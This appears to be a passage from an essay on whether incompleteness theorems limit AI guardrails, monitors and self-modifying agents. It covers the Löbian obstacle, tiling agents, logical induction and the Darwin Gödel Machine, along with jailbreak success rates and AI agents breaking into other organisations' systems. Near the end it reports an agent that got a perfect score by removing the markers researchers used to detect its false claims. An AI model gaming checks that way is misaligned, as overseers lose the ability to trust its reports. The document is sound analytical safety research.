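The set of unacceptable prompts is now finite, and Vassilev considers two cases. In one, every unacceptable prompt can be output by a program of at most n bits. The statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is then false for every such x, so the checker never accepts it. Vassilev writes that the theorem is satisfied, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker fails to verify, and a checker that does not accept a false statement is working properly.

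In the other case, at least one unacceptable prompt has no program that short, and Vassilev repeats the earlier argument. The argument works only if the search algorithm, which includes the checker, is shorter than n bits. When the set of prompts is finite, some checkers are too long for that. A program can print any prompt by storing it in full, so once n is somewhat larger than the window, the statement that a prompt has no program that short is false for every prompt that fits. Only finitely many statements of this form are therefore true. A checker with all of them as axioms would verify every one, so the theorem does not hold for every checker.

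A checker like that would be far too large to build. For a checker of realistic size, the second case does produce truths it can't verify, but they are still truths about compression. Vassilev puts the average token at four characters, so a window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits of ordinary text, which is plenty of room for strings more complex than a modest checker can certify.

If prompts have a maximum length, perfect filtering is possible in principle, because a table could store the correct verdict for each prompt. Nobody could build the table, and people may disagree about what belongs in it, but neither of these serious obstacles comes from incompleteness.

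### When an exact guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a theorem about the verdicts of a guard, a program that reads a model's output and always decides whether to block it. A guard is exact if it blocks every output that the policy forbids and no others. Assuming the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

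An exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide the question, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and an exact guard's verdicts decide the question. If no algorithm can decide it, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, one could store a list of them and reverse the guard's verdict on each, which would give an algorithm that decides the question.

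Whether perfect enforcement is possible therefore depends on the policy. An exact guard exists for a rule that forbids certain phrases, but not for the rule "never output a false statement of arithmetic", because no algorithm can tell which statements of arithmetic are true. Incompleteness and undecidability matter for this rule because it is itself about truth. There is also no exact guard for a rule that forbids programs that would behave in a certain way when run.

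Even for these policies, a guard can block every forbidden output, for instance by blocking everything, but any guard that does so also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues add that their results set no minimum for the average error rate, since the infinitely many mistakes might involve strings that hardly ever occur. They recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect should specify which errors are acceptable, how often, and against what kind of attacker.

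*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result for a guardrail between an agent and the computer that runs its programs. It also proves that no finite blacklist of programs blocks all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many. This is correct for a list that names programs one at a time, but a finite set of *rules* can block them all, because a single rule, such as "run nothing", can cover infinitely many programs.

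A guard inspects a program before it runs, while a monitor watches it run and can stop it before each action. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. For example, no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will ever try to delete a file. A monitor can still enforce a rule against deleting files, because it only has to recognise the delete command and refuse to carry it out, without predicting what the program would have done later.

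Amer and colleagues therefore prefer to check each action when the agent attempts it, rather than judge a request for that action beforehand. This works when the monitor sees every action and can tell a forbidden one from a permitted one. That condition holds for deleting a file but often fails for sending an email, because whether the email does harm may depend on who reads it and what they do next. Amer and colleagues also warn that a guard may withhold information that people need to notice a danger, find a remedy or see that the policy itself is wrong.

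### Vassilev's defence, and the record of failures

In a news release of 9 June 2026, NIST presented an AI system's guardrails as a system built on a finite number of rules, the kind that Gödel's theorems cover. Vassilev said in the release that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". But having finitely many rules is not enough for the theorems to apply, and a list of banned topics or a trained classifier is not a formal system.

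Vassilev also described Gödel's result as if adding statements to a theory removed contradictions and then led to new ones. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated this account. But adding a theory's Gödel sentence as an axiom leaves the theory incomplete and need not produce a contradiction.

Part of Vassilev's defence does not depend on Gödel. He argues that human language is so rich that attackers have practically limitless ways to hide a harmful intention. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason to expect filters to miss some attacks. It is a claim about language and how well present filters understand it, so it has to be tested by experiment.

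The experiments do show that guardrails often fail. Vassilev cites a large public competition, reported in 2025, in which prompt attacks against language-model agents succeeded nearly every time. Help Net Security reports that a Stanford laboratory got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. Both are older models, and the laboratory retrained them to get past their safeguards, so its results are not evidence about prompt attacks.

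The record of successful attacks in the competition is good evidence that operators should not rely on guardrails alone, and this evidence does not depend on Vassilev's proof. His theorem would still hold if every attack had failed, so it cannot explain why attacks succeeded.

Vassilev recommends that defenders search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The advice is sensible, but the proof gives no particular reason to follow it. The theorem holds however many updates defenders make, and it has no bearing on whether those updates make attacks more expensive.

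Others treat the matter as closed. disesdi, who writes a newsletter on AI security and teaches a course on threat modelling, calls the result "pure, logical, mathematical fact" and concludes that guardrails cannot secure AI. A valid proof establishes only the statement it proves, which here is about complexity. The conclusion about guardrails is a separate claim.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also doubt that AI can come with hard guarantees, and argue that laws and companies should restrict how people use it. They draw on several years of building a system of cooperating agents that estimates what companies are worth. That experience is limited, but it does concern what AI agents do.

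### Whether incompleteness makes machines harmless

The same confusion can also reassure people that no machine could outdo or seriously endanger them. The argument is that a machine can never establish its own Gödel sentence but people can, so people will always be able to do something the machine cannot. Turing had already noticed that people feel superior when they catch a machine in an error, and he gave that feeling little weight.

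Lucas and Penrose failed to support the claim that people can always establish the machine's Gödel sentence. Even if the claim were true, the reassuring conclusion would not follow. A chess program beats every human player although it proves nothing about arithmetic. Very few tasks require a machine to establish its Gödel sentence, so being unable to do so would rarely stop it from outperforming people.

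In security, incompleteness is worse for the defender than for the attacker. Kang and Kim contrast two claims. "This program has no flaw that an attacker can use" is finitely refutable, but it may be true and still unprovable in a given system. "This program has such a flaw" can be proved with one input that triggers the flaw, because the record of a successful attack amounts to a proof that even weak systems of arithmetic can check. So incompleteness may prevent defenders from proving that a safe program is safe, but it never prevents a search from finding a working attack.

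Kang and Kim describe AI systems that write programs and those that prove theorems as running the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes a candidate and a mechanical check accepts or rejects it. They prove that a better proposer does not make an undecidable question decidable. If the loop must stop after a limited number of attempts, its "yes" is always right, but it will answer "no" to infinitely many problems that do have a solution. A better proposer still finds more of the solutions within the limit. This matters for computer security because the undecidability theorem puts no useful bound on how many flaws an attacker finds.

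A Gödelian limit on machines should be easiest to see in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on roughly four thousand problems. According to Kang and Kim, press reports counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and by 9 October OpenAI was describing 719. Many come with formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel, a small central program, checks every step.

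Some of the manuscripts have been verified more thoroughly than others. OpenAI states that it has not formalized all the results and that some of the unformalized ones could have problems. One of the most striking claims is about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. Mathematicians could not previously rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, and the new claim is that none has a real part above ⅞. OpenAI's catalogue includes this result in Lean but, as of 9 October, listed its review status as unchecked. The result was also one of two that were not produced by the usual procedure. When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

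It is too early to treat the zeta result as established, but the case against the reassuring argument requires only that some of the formal proofs are correct and new. If they are, the incompleteness of Lean's logic did not prevent a program from finding them, just as the incompleteness of Isabelle/HOL did not prevent the verification of seL4. Vassilev says that his theorems still allow AI systems to prove truths that people do not know, and that these systems have limits similar to those of humans.

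These results do not refute Lucas or Penrose, who could answer that a machine may find proofs without understanding them. But a machine without understanding can still be dangerous. According to Kang and Kim, and Dhar and Sedoc, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers or exploited flaws in their websites several times in 2026.

### Stopping a machine with a paradox

In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the crew disable an android by presenting it with the liar paradox. If such sentences really stopped machines, they would be a convenient way to shut one down in an emergency.

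A program can get stuck if it has to search the proofs of a consistent system until it finds a proof of that system's Gödel sentence. But it would also get stuck searching for a proof of 0 = 1, which isn't paradoxical. Both searches run forever because they have no limit, and programmers routinely prevent this by stopping a search after a fixed time. OpenAI's model produced far fewer manuscripts than it had problems, so it must have left many problems without a published result, but it still worked on others.

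The liar sentence does not start a search in most systems. A language model that receives "This sentence is false" does as much arithmetic per token of its reply as it would for any other text of that length. It can explain the paradox, change the subject or give a bad answer, and it does not have to decide whether the sentence is true. People can read the sentence without harm for much the same reason.

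A Gödel sentence is even less suited to stopping an agent than a paradox is, because it isn't contradictory. Even if part of an agent ran forever trying to decide one, the rest could keep acting, unless its designers had made every action wait for the answer.

### Agents that have to prove something first

Designers could build an agent that takes an action only after its formal system has proved that the action meets some condition. If the system cannot prove this, the agent will not take the action, even if the condition holds and the action would do good. Limits on what the system can prove therefore limit what the agent can do. Löb's theorem then matters in practice, because it makes it hard for the agent to approve a successor that reasons in the same formal system.

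## Agents that act only on proofs, where the theorems do apply

A program that improves itself may damage the part of itself that evaluates later changes. As a safeguard, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the program change its code only after proving that the change is useful. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program of this kind that can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

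### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher works in a formal system A, whose axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise, typically the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. A can describe the software that contains it without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

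The machine rewrites itself as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a candidate replacement for the software and a proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so an invalid step cannot get in.
2. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the proof. It accepts only a "target theorem", which states that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher utility than keeping the present software.
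3. If that time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

If the machine keeps its present software, it continues to search and adopts any better replacement it finds. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if A is consistent, every rewrite the machine adopts is better than continuing to search for another.

The optimality theorem needs the axiom system A to be sound about utility, and consistency does not quite guarantee this if the machine's life has no fixed limit. Suppose A includes the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and the environment offers a huge reward for finding a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The machine's present software is about to take a small reward for ordinary work. The machine proves from A that searching for the contradiction is better, so it switches to the search and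 never earns anything, even though A may be consistent.

Schmidhuber accepts that incompleteness limits his machine. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He also considers whether Rice's theorem leaves only trivial improvements provable. He replies that the theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life.

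Schmidhuber does not think the limits should worry anyone, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is true only of people who also insist on proof. Engineers often adopt a change because it worked well in tests, whereas a Gödel machine with only test results would keep its old software.

Löb's theorem also complicates one of Schmidhuber's own examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. A faster searcher is valuable mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner, and the machine adopts those rewrites because A proves that they are good. To justify the speedup this way, the machine must prove in A that what A proves about rewrites is true, and Löb's theorem severely restricts such proofs.

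### A successor that reasons in the same system

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They wanted agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

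Agent 1 is a program that runs a waterworks. It performs an act a only if it finds a proof of Safe(a), the sentence "performing act a causes no flood", in a consistent formal system T that contains Peano arithmetic. Otherwise it does nothing, which we assume is harmless. Its engineers give it the option of installing a replacement, Agent 2, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but runs on a faster computer. Installation is an act, so Agent 1 needs a proof in T that installing Agent 2 is safe.

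Agent 1 cannot check each of Agent 2's future acts, because Agent 2 is meant to find plans that Agent 1 would miss. Agent 1 therefore needs a general argument that those acts will be safe. The obvious one is that Agent 2 performs an act only if T proves the act safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe. A single act, V, shows the flaw in this argument. V is opening the main sluice gate, which would flood the town.

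1. For the general argument, T must prove "if T proves Safe(a), then Safe(a)" for every act a that Agent 2 could perform.
2. V is one of those acts, so T must prove Prov(Safe(V)) → Safe(V).
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable here, then P" already proves P. So T proves Safe(V).
4. Agent 1's own rule now permits it to open the gate.

The same reasoning works for every other act. If T could prove Agent 2 safe in this way, it would prove every act safe, and its proofs could not distinguish safe acts from unsafe ones.

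Treating the gate as a separate case does not solve Agent 1's problem. T may well prove that opening the gate is *not* safe, but to conclude that Agent 2, a copy of Agent 1, will leave it shut, Agent 1 must also prove that T contains no proof of Safe(V). An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a proof would show that T is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem T cannot show that.

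Agent 2 may still be safe. If T is sound, Agent 2 never opens the gate, and engineers who trust T can see this. The obstacle makes Agent 1 reject a harmless improvement. The danger arises if the designers carelessly repair this by giving T an axiom stating that all of T's own theorems are true, including those that depend on the new axiom. T then becomes inconsistent and certifies every act. Penrose's premise that he knew his own soundness led to a similar contradiction.

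The obstacle arises only when Agent 1 must trust whatever Agent 2 will prove. If the engineers fit a lock that Agent 2 cannot open, Agent 1 can prove directly that the gate will stay shut. If Agent 2 is instead limited to proofs of up to a million lines, Agent 1 could check all of those proofs and confirm that none ends in Safe(V), but this would take at least as much work as Agent 2's own search. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents with limited time and memory.

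Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose that each of two programs cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will cooperate. Let C be the sentence "both cooperate". If T proved C, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, and T can prove this. So T proves Prov(C) → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Given enough time, both programs find this proof and cooperate, although neither assumed at the start that the other would.

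### Weaker successors

One way around the obstacle is for each agent to reason in a weaker system than its builder. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that what T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, because it can prove that T₉₉ is reliable. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the latest agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve a further successor on general grounds.

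Starting from a higher system delays the end of the descent but doesn't prevent it. Even if the series of systems is extended past the finite numbers with ordinals, the descent must end, for the same reason that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. But the delay can be very long. A program can easily generate the axioms of T with a subscript of a trillion, which would allow a trillion generations.

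The practical drawback therefore seems smaller than the theoretical one. Each successor is supposed to be more capable than its predecessor but must use a weaker mathematical theory, and even a tiny change to the program requires another step down. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted an agent that could trust a successor as mathematically strong as itself.

### An unspecified number of steps

Benja Fallenstein, another researcher associated with MIRI, found a way to keep the same system in every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. The system is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol K, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For every statement φ about K, there is also an axiom of trust:

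If K > 0 and this system proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

Agents at the waterworks now act only if the system proves that there will be no flood for the next K steps. Agent 1 considers installing Agent 2, which takes one step. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. If K is above 0, Agent 2 will act only when it has a proof that the next K steps are free of floods. By the axiom of trust, Agent 1 can conclude that K − 1 of those steps will be free of floods. Agent 1 can check the installation step for itself, which brings the total to K. So Agent 1 can approve a successor that uses exactly the same system.

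The theorems of this system are true whichever number K stands for, by induction. If K is 0, the axioms of trust are vacuously true. If the theorems are true when K is n, the axioms of trust are true when K is n + 1, and so the theorems are too. A proof that the next K steps are safe therefore shows that any number of steps will be safe.

Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the system cannot prove that K is above 0. If it could, it would prove "if P is provable here, then P" for every statement P that does not mention K, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove all those statements. The same restriction limits what the method can do. When Agent 2 proves something that does not involve K, such as that a new pump design will work, Agent 1 can conclude only that the design will work if K is above 0, and it can never prove that K is above 0. The designers therefore have to express every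 goal in terms of a number of remaining steps.

### The procrastination paradox

Another idea is to let the chain of trust go on forever, so that T₁ proves T₂ sound, T₂ proves T₃ sound, and so on. Herreshoff constructed a series of this kind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about all such series. If every system extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then every system has only nonstandard models, which contain more than the ordinary whole numbers. Each system therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

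An example shows why. Somebody has to press a button once, on any day. A different agent is on duty each day, and the agent on day n reasons in Tₙ. It presses the button unless it can prove that somebody will press it on a later day.

1. The agent on day n thinks about tomorrow's agent, which will either press the button or have a proof in the next system that somebody will press it later.
2. Tₙ proves that the next system is sound, so in the second case somebody really will press it later.
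3. In both cases, somebody presses the button after day n. Today's agent has now proved this, so it does not press the button.
4. The same reasoning is available every day, so nobody ever presses it.

Every agent has proved something false, but their proof systems can still be consistent, because no finite number of days without a press refutes the claim that somebody will eventually press the button. In a nonstandard model, somebody presses it on a "day" that comes after every ordinary day.

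This repair is less harmful for claims that a finite amount of evidence could refute, because the systems are still consistent. If one of these agents proves that there will never be a flood, then no flood will happen, but the agents fail at tasks they can put off.

A deadline removes the paradox, since the agent on the last day has nobody to rely on. Another fix is to make the reward shrink with each day of delay. The discussion in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a more general condition, that the utility function be continuous, so that events after some sufficiently late time make almost no difference. "1 if anyone ever presses the button, otherwise 0" is not continuous, because the utility is 1 however late the button is pressed but 0 if it is never pressed. One contributor doubts the condition because it implies that, for some t, a wonderful civilisation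 that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

According to the same discussion, researchers can build agents that do press the button, but these agents lack the kind of trust in their successors that the work was meant to achieve.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem depends on certainty, because its proof assumes that a system that proves both A and "if A, then B" also proves B. High confidence does not carry over to conclusions in this way. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two statements may be only 98% sure of what follows from them together, and longer arguments reduce confidence further. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

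In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to the sentence φ. For all rational numbers a and b, the system satisfies

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The quotation marks mean that the system refers to φ by its code number. If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

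In his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky explains why the system has to leave this small gap, using a sentence H equivalent to "the probability of H is below 0.3".

- If P(H) were below 0.3, the formula would make the system certain that it is below 0.3. That is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1.
- If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0.
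- So P(H) is exactly 0.3. If the system were certain of that, it would again be certain that H is false.

The system therefore assigns a probability of 0.3 to its own probability being very slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or higher. It is certain only that the probability is within any given margin of 0.3, however small.

Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but the proof does not give a way to compute it. Yudkowsky stressed that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version and a worked example of an agent that uses it to modify itself. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, which describes the trade-off, adds that Christiano's logic also fails the button test. So do reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions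 about programs that can consult those same devices.

Readers of Yudkowsky's announcement also found that a reflectively consistent agent, whose probabilities satisfy the formula, can still make bad decisions. Let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. An agent can take either $5 or a bet that pays $10 if G is false. The bet is worth $9 on average. But the formula allows the agent to be certain that it will take the $5, and to believe that *if* it took the bet, G would probably be true. The agent therefore values the bet at less than $5 and takes the $5, as it expected.

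### What a logical inductor trusts

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that a computer can carry out, at least in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor revises these probabilities every day while a theorem prover slowly lists what follows from some axioms. One can treat the probabilities as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's prices while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than the usual standard for rational belief, which requires that no bookmaker be able to exploit you at all. Garrabrant and his colleagues use the weaker standard because nobody can see every consequence of their beliefs at once.

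One of their theorems is about self-trust. Let n be today, let f(n) be a later day, and let p be a probability. Then

Eₙ[ 1(φ) × I(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ I(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ].

Eₙ is today's expectation, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if false. I(...) is 0 if the later probability of φ is at most p, 1 if it is clearly above p, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above p. The sign ≳ means the left side may be smaller than the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The statement φ and the number p may change from day to day, as long as an efficient program can generate the statements and the inductor's prices determine p in a suitably simple way.

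By the theorem, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least about p now. If Agent 1 were a logical inductor, then assuming that its future self will be more than 99% sure an act is safe, it would be at least roughly 99% sure too. It would not need to know how its future self will reach that view.

This is close to what the Löbian obstacle prevents, but it is more limited. It holds only in the long run, and the theorem does not specify when the inductor becomes reliable. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property applies to the same algorithm after more thinking time, not to a redesigned successor. It also covers only beliefs, so designers would still have to add a rule for choosing actions.

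The second incompleteness theorem also limits logical inductors. If Peano arithmetic is consistent and a logical inductor learns from its theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to that consistency converges to a value below 1. But for any length that a program can specify in advance, the inductor becomes almost certain over time that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within that length. This may be enough for an agent, because it never has to rely on infinitely many proofs at once.

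### Whether an agent would want to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues try to prove a similar result about trust for agents that maximise expected utility. They define trust by preference, so one version of an agent trusts another if the first would not choose to modify the second.

Some agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Gödel. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads keeps its $10. Before the toss, it would prefer to be an agent that pays, because paying gains $45 on average. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself. An "updateless" agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself here.

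Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. For any plan that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying one. They find this version unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice and never has to trust a later decision.

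In a more realistic version, the agent makes each decision separately and does not know in advance what it will decide later. This fits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions nobody can predict. The proof now needs five assumptions. One is that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

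They call their results mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are far from giving practical advice. The theorems also cover a narrower problem than the one Agent 1 faced. An agent that sees no advantage in changing itself will stay as it is, but that doesn't help it recognise that a faster and better successor is safe. Demski and colleagues suspect that a full theory will combine updateless decisions with a modified form of logical induction, but nobody has yet shown how to combine them.

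### Whether the obstacle matters

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list "Vingean reflection" as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. Critics have doubted since 2013 that the Löbian obstacle deserves so much attention.

They argue that real agents will rely on probable reasoning and tests, as people do when they change their habits or their software. Even some people close to MIRI expected the first powerful systems to look nothing like theorem provers. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) thought that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower methods, unlike anything one would design for safety from the start. This prediction about how companies would build AI has held up well. Language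 models do not prove that an action is safe before they take it, so the Löbian obstacle does not limit them.

Critics also say that an agent committed to proofs can avoid the problem by choosing successors that are easy to verify. It can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every move between groups that the new program might cause, and check that none leads to a harmful group. A program can carry out this check, and the check does not depend on the claim that everything T proves is true. More simply, the designers can demand a separate proof of safety for each change.

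Defenders reply that the designers accept the rule because they infer that a change with a proof of safety is safe, but Agent 1 cannot make that inference about Agent 2. Detailed checking may be enough for the first few successors, but the millionth version may use principles that neither the designers nor the first version could understand. The only argument left would be the general one that each version builds only safe successors because its predecessor made sure of it.

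The critics' answer works when people can state the property they want in advance and a fixed checker can enforce it in every version of the agent. Neither Löb's theorem nor Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about systems that rewrite themselves rules this out. The defenders have a stronger case when safety depends on the successor's judgement, for example about which of its plans would hurt people, because no fixed checker can replace trust in how the successor reasons.

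Defenders also argue that small risks accumulate over many changes, as they do over many steps in the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the agent has practically no chance of keeping them through a billion changes. If the risk per change is one in a trillion, the agent has about a 99.9% chance of keeping them. Tests alone cannot establish such a low rate, since 95% confidence would require about three trillion trials without a failure. Defenders conclude that an agent would need something like formal proof for most of its changes.

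The calculation assumes that a corrupted version never gets repaired. If people or other systems can detect a bad change and undo it, the risk need not accumulate. The changes may also be far from independent, because one well-chosen safeguard can protect against the same error in all of them. A proof also does not make the risk one in a trillion if its assumptions about the hardware or the world are less certain than that. The argument still counts against a system that makes a very large number of changes that nobody can reverse.

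A more modest defence is that the obstacle is evidence of a gap in theory. Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it reasons about and must also reason about itself. Nobody has an adequate account of when such an agent has good reason to trust a more capable version of itself. The Löbian obstacle shows that one natural account fails. Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids the contradiction but does not provide an adequate account, as the agent that turned down a $9 bet illustrates.

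### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement of proof. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score has fallen, because a later round might produce a better agent from it.

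After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents improved the code around the language model without changing the model, for example by giving the model better tools for viewing and editing files and by having it try several solutions and choose among them.

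A Gödel machine would probably have made none of these changes, since nobody knows how to prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs. The experiment is therefore evidence against Schmidhuber's remark that people can do little without a proof. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not limit this kind of self-improvement, because the system never has to prove anything about its successors.

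But a good average score on a few hundred tasks is weak evidence about rare failures, and a program can raise its score without doing what its designers want. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents that stopped falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. Requiring proofs would not necessarily have prevented this. If the designers had defined utility as the score, a Gödel machine could in principle have proved that removing the markers was useful.

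The tests also measure how well an agent writes code, which is not the same as how good its successors will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. They therefore estimate that potential from the scores of all its descendants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine's decisions. But they can only estimate it from descendants they have already built and tested, while Agent 1 had to decide before Agent 2 had done anything.
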